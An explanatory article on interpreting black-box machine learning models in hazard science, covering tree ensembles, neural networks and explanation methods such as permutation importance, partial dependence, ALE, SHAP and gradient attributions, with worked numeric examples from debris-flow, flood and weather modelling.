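# Interpreting Black-Box Machine Learning Models in Environmental and Hazard Science

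## What makes a hazard model a black box, and what would it mean to interpret it?

Machine learning builds a predictive model by fitting a flexible formula to past examples, whereas traditional modellers write the rules from known physics. In environmental and hazard science, the examples are records of floods, landslides, wildfires and storms, along with the terrain and weather that accompanied them. Scientists and public agencies use the fitted models to draw risk maps, forecast rivers and prepare warnings. Many of these models are black boxes, meaning that a person can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the model gets from one to the other. For example, a map may give one hillside a 70% chance of sliding and its neighbour 20%, and a geologist may be unable to tell from the model why they differ. Research on this problem is called interpretable machine learning or explainable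 artificial intelligence (XAI).

### From one tree to a forest

After a wildfire, heavy rain can turn a burned slope into a debris flow, a fast landslide of mud, rock and water. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Post-Wildfire Debris-Flow Prediction* (Ledingham, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares fifteen models on 1,550 records from the US Geological Survey. Each record describes one burned basin in one storm, and debris flows occurred in 334 of these cases. Each record has ten features (input variables), including the peak rainfall intensity over 15 minutes, the share of the basin that is both steep and badly burned, and the erodibility of the soil. No single feature separates the two outcomes. The median peak intensity was about 27 mm per hour where a flow occurred and 14 where none did, but both groups include storms that reached 112.

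A decision tree handles this overlap by repeatedly splitting the records. McGovern, Lagerquist and colleagues (2019), in *Making the Black Box More Transparent*, describe it as a flowchart whose decision points a computer has learned. In an invented example, four of ten basins produced a flow. The algorithm tries many yes-or-no questions, each comparing one feature with a threshold, and keeps the question that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed. A common measure of mixing is the Gini impurity, 1 − p² − (1 − p)², where p is the share of basins with a flow. It is 0 for a pure group, 0.5 for an even mix, and 0.48 for the ten basins before any split.

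Suppose the tree first splits the basins by whether rainfall peaked at 20 mm per hour or more. The five basins below that threshold had no flow, and four of the five in the wetter group did. The two groups have impurities of 0 and 0.32, which average 0.16, two-thirds less than before the split. The tree could then split the wetter group by whether more than 30% of the basin is steep and badly burned, which might separate the one basin without a flow from the other four. For a new basin, the tree's output is the fraction of training basins in the same final group that had a flow.

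Anyone can follow this tree, which predicts a debris flow when hard rain falls on a lot of steep, burned ground. But small changes in the data can produce a very different tree, as McGovern and colleagues note. A random forest addresses this by growing hundreds of trees, each on a random resample of the records and with only a few randomly chosen features available at each split, and then averaging their outputs. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, compared single trees with forests on standard test sets. The error in recognising letters fell from 12.4% for a single tree to 3.4% for a forest, and the error on a satellite data set fell from 14.8% to 8.6%. Breiman, who developed random forests, graded single trees A+ for interpretability and forests F.

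A forest is hard to interpret because it contains so many questions. If it has 500 trees and each is ten questions deep, a single basin passes through 5,000 questions. The same feature appears in hundreds of places, with different thresholds and after different earlier questions, and the final probability is an average that may not match the output of any individual tree. Each step is as simple as it was in the ten-basin example, but there are too many for a person to keep track of. Forests are still in everyday use. For example, *Spatial Heterogeneity-Aware Multi-Hazard Susceptibility and Risk Mapping at Regional Scale* (2026) uses them to map where floods and landslides are likely.

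Boosted-tree models, of which XGBoost is the best known, build their trees in sequence. Suppose the first tree stops after the rainfall question and predicts 0.8 for all five wet basins. That is 0.2 too low for the four that produced a flow and 0.8 too high for the fifth. In simplified form, the second tree fits these errors, the third fits the errors that remain, and the prediction is the sum of all the trees' outputs. Reading one tree alone is even less useful than with a forest, because each later tree only corrects those before it.

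### Networks for maps, rivers and weather

A neural network consists of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as setting negative values to zero. Training compares the output with the known answer and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. Even a tiny network can be hard to understand from its weights. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained one to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three short equations that meteorologists use as a standard example of chaos. The network had hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 units, with about 13,000 adjustable numbers in total, and reproduced the system almost perfectly. All of these numbers can be inspected, but nothing in the training ties any one of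 them to a term in the equations.

Convolutional networks slide small filters, each a grid of weights, across a map or image. Each filter produces a new map of where its pattern occurs. Pooling layers then shrink these maps, so later filters cover larger areas and respond to larger shapes. McGovern and colleagues used a convolutional network to estimate the chance that a storm will produce a tornado within an hour. Its main input is a grid of 32 by 32 points with 12 radar variables at each. Several rounds of filtering and pooling turn this grid into 6,400 numbers, which three ordinary layers reduce to 404, then 20, then a single probability. The step from 6,400 to 404 alone uses more than 2.5 million weights.

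River flow depends on what fell weeks or months earlier, so hydrologists often predict it with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent neural network. An LSTM processes a weather record one day at a time and carries a list of numbers, the cell state, from each day to the next. The update is c(today) = f × c(yesterday) + i × g, where g is new information from today's weather and f and i are "gates", values between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old cell state to keep and how much new information to add. Snow that falls in January can therefore still affect the predicted flow in April. Training determines what each number in the cell state tracks, and no hydrologist has labelled one of them "snow".

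An AI weather model is a deep network trained on past weather data to forecast the atmosphere without solving the physical equations. It takes in temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at points around the globe and predicts the same variables some hours later. It then uses its own output as the next input. With six-hour steps, an eight-day forecast needs 32 passes through the network, and explaining why a storm appears on day eight means tracing it back through all of them. Higgs and colleagues point out that errors also carry over from step to step and can distort explanations as well as forecasts.

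### Physics-based models are hard to follow too

The older, physics-based weather models are also hard to understand in full. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the leading ones. When it began operational forecasting in 1979, its model computed the weather at 48 latitudes and 15 vertical levels; the number of latitudes has since grown to 2,560. By about 2018 the code had passed 2 million lines, according to ECMWF's *How did the Integrated Forecasting System get its name?* The code and documentation are now spread across so many repositories that staff are piloting an AI assistant to help navigate them (Albughdadi, Sleigh and colleagues, 2026, *Making sense of complexity*).

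Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, take it as an axiom that learned models differ from classical ones only in size, not in kind. In their view, both are functions with parameters fitted to measurements, and the same scientific questions apply to both. O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, agree that no human can know all of a modern climate model's code or follow its calculations through time. But they see a difference in how the models are built. A physics-based model has separate components for clouds, radiation and the land surface, so when the output is wrong, a scientist can often find the component at fault.

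Their example dates from 1995, when a group of climate models wrongly implied that the Southern Hemisphere's oceans carried heat northward. Researchers suspected the models' clouds, so they replaced the simulated effects of clouds on radiation with observed ones, and the heat transport turned southward. There is no obvious equivalent for the 2.5 million weights in the tornado network, because nobody assigned a function to any group of them. The contrast has limits, since the components of a climate model interact so strongly that its behaviour is not the sum of theirs, and engineers can design some networks with meaningful parts. Still, it explains the difference between a black box and a model that is only complex better than size does. People don't follow either kind of model from end to end, but they usually know where to start looking in a physics-based one.

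O'Loughlin and colleagues distinguish three levels of understanding. Instrumental understanding is knowing that a model passed its tests. Statistical understanding is knowing how its outputs vary with its inputs. Component-level understanding is knowing which part of the model is responsible for a success or a failure. By their account, most explanation tools for black-box models reach only the statistical level.

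### Interpretability, explainability, transparency

Authors use "interpretability" and "explainability" in conflicting ways. In *A Machine Learning Explainability Tutorial for Atmospheric Sciences*, Flora, Potvin and colleagues list definitions from ten sources, several of which do not distinguish the two terms. Their own definitions, which Higgs and colleagues adopt, are the clearest for hazard work. They define interpretability as the degree to which a person can understand a model without extra tools, and explainability as the degree to which a person can approximately understand a black-box model using tools applied after training. The output of such a tool is called a post-hoc explanation.

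Interpretability is a matter of degree. Flora and colleagues adopt a scheme from earlier work in which a fully interpretable model meets three conditions: a person can consider the whole model at once, each part makes sense on its own, and a person can understand how training produced the model. A linear regression with a few inputs meets all three. Flora and colleagues call a shallow decision tree partially interpretable, and a dense forest of decision trees or a deep network uninterpretable.

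Critics of post-hoc explanations object that they are only approximate, and would rather use only models that people can read directly. Flora and colleagues answer that an exact account of a black box would be as hard to understand as the box itself, and that meteorologists already use simpler theories in place of the full equations of fluid motion to reason about the atmosphere. The comparison is only partly fair, because meteorologists derive those theories from the full equations and know under what conditions they hold, whereas a post-hoc explanation rarely comes with a statement of where it fails.

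Transparency is a weaker property than interpretability. *Towards a Collective Agenda on AI for Earth Science Data Analysis* (2021) calls a model transparent if people can access its components and, ideally, justify its design choices. A network whose developers publish all its weights and training code is transparent in this sense but is still a black box.

Other researchers define these terms differently. Mengaldo, in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, imagines a network that predicts heatwaves in Indochina, and a map showing that it relied mainly on rising temperatures over the previous two days. Flora and colleagues would call that map an explanation. Mengaldo calls it interpretability, because it identifies what data the network used, and reserves "explanation" for the scientist's account of why those data matter. Gambhir and colleagues make a similar distinction, in which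 interpretability concerns a model's structure and explainability requires connecting that structure to knowledge of the physical system. A reader who sees a flood model described as "explainable" therefore needs to check which definition the writer is using.

A global explanation describes a model's behaviour over a whole data set. For example, *An interpretable and transferable model for shallow landslides detachment* (2024) reports that its random forest ranked slope far above every other feature. A local explanation describes a single prediction, and it can differ from the global one without either being wrong. Rainfall features rank highest overall in the debris-flow models of Ledingham and colleagues, but if one storm drops the same rain on two neighbouring basins, rainfall cannot explain why the model rates only one of them dangerous.

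### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a model, and trustworthiness is the set of qualities that justify that reliance. A forecaster may ignore a model with an excellent record, or rely on a poor one because its maps look right. Much of the literature on explanation conflates the two concepts. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning for Weather and Climate Prediction* (2024) argues that users will trust a model more if its logic agrees with atmospheric science, which is a claim about trust. Prieto Nemesio and Clare (2024), in *Explainable AI*, a course at ECMWF, teach that methods that cannot explain their predictions are potentially untrustworthy, which is a claim about the model itself. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the second. Higgs and colleagues warn that an explanation can match what a scientist already believes and still misdescribe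 what the model does, in which case it raises trust without making the model more trustworthy.

### Who wants an explanation, and for what

Scientists give four main reasons for wanting explanations. The first is to find errors. For example, 61% of the debris-flow records come from southern California, so a model could learn a pattern that holds there but not in Idaho. A list of the features the model relies on may expose this before anyone issues a warning. The second is to check that the model makes physical sense. More intense rain should raise the predicted chance of a flow, and Ledingham and colleagues tested whether the leading models behaved this way. The third is to discover processes that scientists do not yet know about, and the fourth is to justify a decision to other people.

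The second and third reasons conflict when a model relies on something we would not expect from physics. A person checking whether the model makes physical sense counts this as a fault, while Mengaldo treats it as the starting point for new science. Which reading is right depends on whether the model has learned something real. Mengaldo openly assumes that it has, but the explanation alone cannot show this.

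These purposes matter to different people. *Applications of Explainable artificial intelligence in Earth system science* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists a question for each of four groups. Researchers who build models want to know how to improve them, and researchers who study the Earth want to know what insight a model offers. Finding errors and making discoveries are therefore mostly their concerns, and global explanations often serve them well. A weather forecaster asks whether a particular forecast is accurate and why. Answering that requires checking whether a single prediction makes physical sense, which calls for a local explanation.

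In the same scheme, policymakers and regulators ask whether the AI is trustworthy. An emergency manager is in a similar position but has less time, and must defend an evacuation order to a mayor, the press and perhaps later an inquiry. O'Loughlin and colleagues doubt that decision-makers need to know exactly how a model reaches its answer; they may instead want an expert they find credible to explain how the model behaves.

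A ranking of ten features gives the resident at the bottom of the burned slope little reason to leave home tonight. Higgs and colleagues expect that neither decision-makers nor affected communities will engage with maps of feature contributions. They add that these people's experience can reveal where a model fails to meet practical needs.

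## How can we tell which inputs a random forest relies on?

Nobody can follow the thousands of questions in a forest, but we can measure how its predictions change when we alter the inputs, or add up how much each feature helped during training. Hazard scientists routinely use both kinds of tool. *The Transparency Revolution in Geohazard Science* (Tosan, Nourani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 studies published between January 2021 and September 2025, most of them on landslides and floods. Models built from many trees were the most common, and SHAP was the standard way to explain them. *Bridging the Gap* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues), a wider review of Earth science, found that researchers mostly explain tree models with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots. These tools can rank the same features differently, largely because they measure different things.

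### Adding up the splits

Impurity importance comes from the tree-building process itself. Each split leaves the records less mixed than before, and the method credits that improvement to the feature in the question. McGovern and colleagues give the formula as

I(j) = (1/T) Σ (N_s / N) × Δi(s)

The sum runs over every split s on feature j in all T trees. N_s is the number of training records that reach the split, N is the total number of records, and Δi(s) is the decrease in impurity that the split produces.

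In the invented ten-basin tree, the rainfall question cut the Gini impurity from 0.48 to 0.16 for all ten basins, so rainfall scores 0.32. The question about steep, burned ground cut it from 0.32 to 0, but only for half the basins, so that feature scores half of 0.32, or 0.16. Rainfall therefore looks twice as important. The training algorithm already computes all these numbers, so the ranking takes almost no extra computation, which helps to explain its popularity.

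Impurity importance can also be badly wrong. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, tested it on data in which no feature was related to the outcome. Each of 1,000 simulated data sets had 120 records and five features, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. A sound measure would score all five alike, but impurity importance strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories.

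The cause is the search for the best split. A yes-or-no feature, such as whether a slope has burned, allows only one way to divide the records. A feature with four categories allows seven, and a map with twenty rock types allows 524,287. With that many possible splits, one will probably separate the outcomes quite well by luck. The tree then splits on that feature, which raises the feature's importance score as if the improvement were real.

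Strobl and colleagues recommend a different kind of forest, whose trees choose a feature with a statistical test that accounts for its number of categories and then look for the best place to split it. Each tree also trains on a random subset of the records with no repeats, because the usual resampling duplicates some records and so exaggerates chance patterns.

Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, found a faster correction. As the forest grows, their algorithm also lets the trees split on a copy of each feature whose values have been shuffled across records. The copy allows as many splits as the original but holds no information about the outcome, so any importance it receives is due to chance. Subtracting the copy's score from the original's removes the bias and adds little computing time.

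Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, identified another fault, which neither correction addresses. In their example, a tree predicts a disease risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. It splits on fever first and then on cough. A second tree makes the same predictions but adds 10 points for a cough, and it splits on cough first. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common and impurity is the variance of the outputs, cough's score falls from 800 in the first tree to 625 in the second, even though cough has a larger effect in the second. The later split gets more credit because it separates the patients who differ most, so the score depends partly on the order of the splits.

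### Shuffling a feature

Permutation importance tests the finished model instead. We first measure the model's error on a set of records. Then we shuffle one column, so that each basin keeps its own slope and soil but gets the rainfall of another basin picked at random, and measure the error again. The importance of feature j is the average increase:

VI(j) = (1/N) Σ [L(y_i, f(x_i with feature j shuffled)) − L(y_i, f(x_i))]

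Here f is the model, x_i holds the features of record i, y_i is the true outcome, and L is a measure of error, such as the squared difference. The method works with any model and needs no retraining. Breiman designed it for forests, where each tree trains on a random resample that leaves out about 37% of the records, which can then serve as that tree's test set.

Permutation importance scores are not higher on average for features with many categories, but Strobl and colleagues found that they vary more from one data set to the next, so a useless feature can rank first by chance. In a second experiment, only the two-category feature was related to the outcome, which occurred 40% of the time in one category and 60% in the other. Permutation importance ranked this feature first in 41% of runs with an ordinary forest and 73% with the recommended forest. When the proportions were 45% and 55%,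 the ordinary forest ranked it first in only 19% of runs, no better than picking one of the five features at random. These data sets were small, as many landslide inventories are. Strobl and colleagues advise repeating the calculation with different random seeds before interpreting a ranking.

### Two rain gauges

Shuffling one feature at a time gives odd results when two features carry the same information. Suppose two rain gauges stand side by side and always show the same reading x, which has a variance of 1. The true outcome is y = x, and the model predicts it perfectly by averaging the two readings.

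If we shuffle the first gauge, each prediction is off by half the difference between two unrelated readings. The square of that difference averages 2, so the squared error rises by ¼ × 2 = 0.5. If we shuffle both gauges together, so that each record gets a matching pair of readings from another record, the squared error rises by 2. Each gauge alone therefore appears only a quarter as important as rainfall really is. With ten identical gauges sharing the weight, the figure for each would be 0.02, and each might rank below a feature that matters far less than rainfall.

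Other tests of the same model give other answers:

| What we do | Rise in squared error |
|---|---|
| Shuffle one gauge | 0.5 |
| Shuffle one gauge, but only among records where the other gauge reads the same | 0 |
| Remove one gauge and train the model again | 0 |
| Shuffle both gauges together | 2 |

These numbers are all correct. The zeros mean that one gauge adds nothing once we have the other, which an agency needs to know if it can only afford to maintain one. The 2 measures how much the model relies on rainfall. A hazard model often has several measures of rain and several of terrain, and shuffling each family as a block (grouped permutation) most fairly shows what the model depends on. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, say the most reliable check they know of is to remove or shuffle pairs of features jointly and then retrain, because single-feature scores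 can't reveal the joint score.

McGovern and colleagues describe a compromise called multipass permutation, which leaves the most important feature shuffled while it tests the remaining ones. In our example, shuffling the second gauge separately while the first stays shuffled raises the error from 0.5 to 1.5. This exposes the overlap between the gauges, but it also makes the second look twice as important as the first, which is odd because the two instruments are identical.

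### Impossible storms

Correlated features can also look too important. Suppose one feature is the rain in the wettest 15 minutes and another is the total for the hour. Shuffling the first may produce a storm with 25 mm in 15 minutes but only 10 mm in the whole hour, which is impossible. The training data contained no such storms, so the forest's predictions for them have little to do with the patterns it learned from real ones.

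Hooker and Mentch trained forests on 200 records with two features whose correlation was 0.9, only the first of which affected the outcome. Where there were data, the forests nearly ignored the second feature. But no records had one feature high and the other low. For those combinations, each tree could only reuse the average outcome of some distant group of records, and which group it used depended partly on the second feature. Shuffling the second feature gave many records such combinations, so their predictions changed and the irrelevant feature scored as important.

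They also ran a larger simulation with ten features and 2,000 records. The forests ranked the features correctly when all were independent. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, the forests ranked both above three other features with the same effect on the outcome, and often above one whose effect was 20% larger. Neural networks made the same error. Linear regression did not, because the true relationship was linear and so the model still predicted correctly for combinations of feature values that the data lacked.

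One remedy is to retrain the model after shuffling, so that it never predicts for impossible inputs. Hooker and Mentch tried this on hourly bicycle rentals with 14 features. Temperature looked important under ordinary shuffling but quite unimportant after retraining, probably because the season and other features carry much of the same information.

Retraining takes time, and it tests a new model rather than the one in use. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) introduced conditional permutation, which keeps the original forest. To test peak rainfall, the method first finds the features correlated with it. For each tree, it uses the thresholds at which the tree splits those features to divide the records into cells. It then shuffles peak rainfall only within each cell, so that a basin in a wet hour gets its new value from another basin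 in a wet hour. It compares the tree's accuracy before and after the shuffle, and averages the difference over all the trees. In 500 simulated data sets, its scores were much closer to the true pattern than ordinary permutation scores, although they still overrated the correlated features a little.

Impossible inputs distort importance scores more in some models than in others. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary and restricted shuffling on 506 records of Boston house prices. In a regression with interaction terms, one feature's score fell from about 220 with ordinary shuffling to 0.72 with restricted shuffling. The forest's scores changed much less. A forest predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data, so its predictions stay within the range of those outcomes even for inputs unlike any it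 was trained on. Its scores can still be wrong, however. In simulations where the correct values were known, ordinary shuffling exaggerated the importance of correlated features in forests. Restricted shuffling brought the scores closer to the correct values, though they varied more than the other models' scores.

These experiments used simulated data or records of bicycles and houses. They show how the error arises, but not how large it is in a particular flood or landslide model. Finding its size requires computing both kinds of score for that model and comparing them.

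Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010) point out in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* that whether the extra credit is an error depends on the purpose. In genetics, a cluster of correlated markers with high scores can help to locate the variant that matters. A geologist exploring a new region might also find it useful to see all the terrain features score highly, but an engineer deciding which sensor to install would not.

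### Drawing the effect of one feature

A ranking can't tell us whether risk rises steadily with rain or jumps at a threshold. For that, the usual tool is a partial dependence plot. We set the peak rainfall of every record to 10 mm per hour, leave everything else as it was, and average the predictions. We repeat this at 20, 30 and so on, and plot the averages:

PD_j(x) = (1/N) Σ f(x_i with feature j set to x)

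An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot draws a separate line for each record instead of the average. The two plots are best read together because the average can hide differences between records. If harder rain raises the risk on burned slopes and makes no difference elsewhere, the average curve shows a moderate rise that is wrong for both kinds of slope. The average can even be flat for a very important feature. This happens if the model multiplies two features centred on zero, because the positive and negative effects cancel.

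Partial dependence also suffers from impossible inputs, since it assigns a cloudburst to every record, including those with almost no rain in the whole hour. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) curves as a replacement. We divide the range of rainfall into intervals that each contain about the same number of records. For every record in an interval, say 20 to 25 mm per hour, we predict once with the rainfall at 20 and once at 25, and take the difference. We average these differences within each interval and then add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest:

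ALE_j(x) = Σ_k (1/n_k) Σ_i [f(z_k, rest of x_i) − f(z_(k−1), rest of x_i)] − constant

The outer sum covers the intervals up to x. Interval k has edges z_(k−1) and z_k and contains n_k records. The constant centres the curve on zero. Each record's value for the feature changes only slightly, so the inputs stay realistic. Both predictions use the same soil and slope, so any separate effects of those features cancel out.

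Apley compared the two methods on 200 records in which two features were almost identical and the outcome was the first plus the square of the second. Apley fitted a tree with 100 final groups to these data. Its partial dependence curve for the first feature was far too high at low values, where the calculation used combinations that never occurred in the data. The ALE curves stayed close to the true line for the first feature and the true parabola for the second. ALE also needs fewer predictions, 25 times fewer with 50 intervals. However, each stretch of an ALE curve comes from different records, so the curve doesn't show what would happen to any one basin as rainfall increased from light to very heavy.

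### Dividing up a single prediction

The tools so far give global explanations. For a local one, hazard scientists usually turn to SHAP.

Suppose a model's average flood probability is 0.10, and it predicts 0.60 for tonight's storm. We want to divide the rise of 0.50 between rainfall and soil moisture. The expected prediction is 0.30 if we know only tonight's rainfall and 0.20 if we know only the soil moisture. If we reveal rainfall first, it receives 0.20 of the rise and soil moisture receives the remaining 0.30. If we reveal soil moisture first, it receives 0.10 and rainfall receives 0.40. Averaged over the two orders, rainfall receives 0.30 and soil moisture 0.20, which add up to 0.50.

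These averages are Shapley values, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who devised them in 1953 to share out the winnings of players who cooperate. For M features, the value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the expected prediction when we know only the values of those features. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

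Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, explain that the Shapley formula appeals to people because it is the only way of dividing the whole amount that meets three conditions. Two features that always contribute equally get equal scores, a feature that never changes anything gets zero, and a feature's score for the sum of two models is the sum of its scores for each. The third condition is convenient for forests, because a forest's SHAP values are the averages of its trees' SHAP values.

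In the flood example, the two features together raise the probability by 0.50, but separately they raise it by only 0.20 and 0.10. The remaining 0.20 comes from the combination of heavy rain and ground that is already wet, and Shapley values split it equally between the two features. Lundberg and colleagues also define SHAP interaction values, which measure this combined effect separately and may be the most interesting values for floods.

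Using the formula directly takes a lot of computation, because ten features form 1,024 sets and 100 features form more than 10³⁰. TreeSHAP, an algorithm by Lundberg and colleagues, uses the structure of the trees to reduce this work. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training records that went that way. It sends all the sets down the tree at once, tracking only the proportion of sets of each size that reaches each final group. The computing time then grows with the square of the tree's depth instead of doubling with every extra feature. TreeSHAP took 0.08 seconds to explain a model with 1,000 trees of depth ten and 100 features.

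Scientists rank features globally by averaging each feature's absolute SHAP values over all records. This ranking can differ from permutation importance, even when all the features are independent, because SHAP measures how much a feature changes the predictions and permutation importance measures how much it improves them. If a forest has fit noise in a feature, that feature may have large SHAP values without making predictions for new storms any more accurate.

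LIME is a simpler method for explaining a single prediction. It makes many slightly altered copies of a record, obtains the forest's prediction for each, and fits a simple model, usually a linear regression, to the results. The coefficients serve as the explanation, but they depend on how much the analyst chooses to alter the copies.

### What if we don't know the rainfall?

SHAP requires the model's expected prediction when some features are unknown, which can be computed in two ways. The identical gauges can again serve as an example, this time with a model that uses only the first gauge and outputs its reading. Both gauges read 2 tonight, and each reads 0 on average.

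Independent treatment (Kumar and colleagues call it "interventional") fills in an unknown gauge with readings from other records, regardless of the known gauge's reading. The first gauge then receives a SHAP value of 2 and the second receives 0, which correctly describes the formula. Conditional treatment fills in only readings that are consistent with the known reading. Since either gauge's reading determines the other's, knowing one is enough to predict 2, and each gauge receives 1 even though the model never uses the second.

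A developer looking for bugs will want the first answer, and a scientist asking which information is useful may well prefer the second. Kumar and colleagues show that both have drawbacks. Treating features as independent gives the model impossible inputs, just as shuffling does. In the Boston data, Borgonovo and colleagues found a case where a regression predicted a house value of 6.0, in thousands of dollars, while the SHAP value for the tax rate was 448. Kumar and colleagues also cite work from 2020 in which researchers deliberately exploited this weakness. They built models that discriminated illegally on real records but not on the artificial ones, so the explanations did not reveal the discrimination.

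Conditional treatment avoids impossible inputs, but it requires a second model of how all the features relate to each other. Its scores also depend on which features are included. If we add an exact copy of the rainfall column to the flood example, the formulas of Kumar and colleagues give soil moisture 0.23 and each rainfall column 0.13. This moves soil moisture to the top of the ranking, even though the model's predictions are the same.

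TreeSHAP exists in both versions. The original weights branches by their share of training records and approximates the conditional version, except that it always assigns zero to a feature that no tree uses. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent. Features in hazard data rarely are. For example, steep slopes have thin soils, and wet hours have intense bursts. Readers of a landslide study that reports "SHAP values" therefore need to know which version it used. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices.

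Tosan and colleagues attribute the popularity of SHAP to its rigorous basis in game theory. But game theory only settles how to share credit among features once we have decided what a missing feature means, and even then the result can mislead. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can be positive for a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction and zero for one that is relevant, though it doesn't establish that such cases are common in practice. Different explanation methods also often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

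### Importance is not cause

A feature can be important to a prediction without causing the hazard. If surveyors record landslides mainly where they can see them from a road, a forest trained on their inventory will predict more landslides near roads, and every tool in this section will correctly show that it relies on distance to the nearest road. Roads also cause landslides, because builders cut into slopes, but an importance score cannot separate this effect from the effect of where surveyors looked.

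Conditional permutation can help if the true cause is among the features. Strobl and colleagues (2008) give a medical example in which hospitals with more complications after surgery also have more deaths, but the association disappears once researchers account for how ill the patients were. If severity of illness has been recorded and included in the model, a conditional score would show that the complication rate adds little. In the landslide inventory, the missing feature would be how carefully the surveyors searched each hillside, which few data sets include.

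Huang and colleagues list mistaking importance for physical causality as a common misreading of explanations in Earth science, and Tosan and colleagues list telling the two apart as one of the field's unsolved problems. The confusion matters most when an agency wants to intervene. A high score for soil moisture shows that the model's predictions depend on soil moisture, but finding out whether draining the slope will make it safe requires an experiment or a physical model.

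Some researchers build causal knowledge into the scores. Kumar and colleagues describe a variant of Shapley values that averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Because rain wets the soil, a hydrologist could insist on revealing rainfall first. In the flood example, rainfall would then receive 0.20 and soil moisture 0.30, the reverse of the original ranking. This reversal comes entirely from the hydrologist's causal knowledge, since the forest and the storm are unchanged.

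## How is a deep network's prediction traced back to its inputs?

A random forest that predicts landslides may have ten features, but a deep network that takes in a weather map has thousands, one for each variable at each grid point. Shuffling the values at one grid point reveals little, because its neighbours carry nearly the same information. Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for most problems with more than 15 or 20 inputs, as Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) note in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*. Most methods for networks therefore use the network's own layers to give each input a score for one prediction. Scientists plot these scores as a heatmap of the places that mattered to the prediction or, for a river model, as a timeline of the days.

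The methods can disagree even about a model as simple as f(x) = x². Suppose x is the wind speed and f(x) is the force on a roof, both in convenient units. When the wind speed is 3, the force is 9.

### The gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes:

S_i = ∂f/∂x_i

If the force is x², where x is the wind speed, its gradient is 2x, which is 6 when x = 3. If the wind speed rises from 3 by 0.01, the force rises by about 0.06.

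Backpropagation computes a network's gradients, both for training and for explaining a prediction. It starts at the output and works back through the layers, multiplying the rates of change along the way. In training, the gradients show how the error depends on each weight and are used to adjust the weights. For an explanation, the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues back to the inputs, so one backward pass gives a score for every grid point.

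Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to make "saliency maps" of photographs. They reasoned that in a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance. A deep network, they argued, is nearly linear for small changes to a given image, with the gradients as its weights. At each pixel, they plotted the largest absolute gradient among the three colour channels. Applied to a storm with 12 radar variables, the same method would show where the network is sensitive, but not to which variable, or whether increasing that variable would raise or lower the prediction.

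Meteorologists were using gradients to trace forecasts back to their inputs long before deep networks became popular. An adjoint model takes one number from a physics-based forecast, such as the kinetic energy of the wind in a region, and calculates how sensitive it is to the starting state of the atmosphere. Higgs and colleagues point out that the result is mathematically the same as a gradient map. Researchers use adjoints to diagnose forecast errors and to decide where extra observations would help most. An adjoint for a physics-based model takes a lot of work to write and maintain, whereas neural network software computes gradients automatically.

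In both cases, the analyst has to pick a single number to explain. An AI weather model outputs whole maps, so the analyst might choose the pressure at the centre of a storm or the average wind along a coast. The choice affects the answer. For example, if warmer water would strengthen the wind in the north and weaken it equally in the south, the gradient of the average wind with respect to water temperature is zero. Higgs and colleagues describe an adjoint study of a badly forecast snowstorm on the US East Coast that traced several quantities separately, including the forecast error and the vertical motion of the air.

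### Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient of 6 measures how much the force would change with a slightly stronger wind, not how much of tonight's force is due to the wind. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more to the predicted capital if it goes into the second investment. But if the person puts $10,000 into the first and $100 into the second, the first contributes $10,500 and the second only $1,000.

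A hydrologist deciding where to measure rainfall more precisely needs the sensitivity, because a small error changes the prediction most where the gradient is large. To explain why tonight's predicted flood is so high, a forecaster needs the contributions instead.

The simplest way to estimate a contribution is to multiply each input by its gradient:

R_i = x_i × ∂f/∂x_i

This is exact for a linear model with no constant term. For the wind it gives 3 × 6 = 18, twice the actual force. The calculation treats the slope as 6 all the way up from calm air, but the slope started at 0 and rose steadily.

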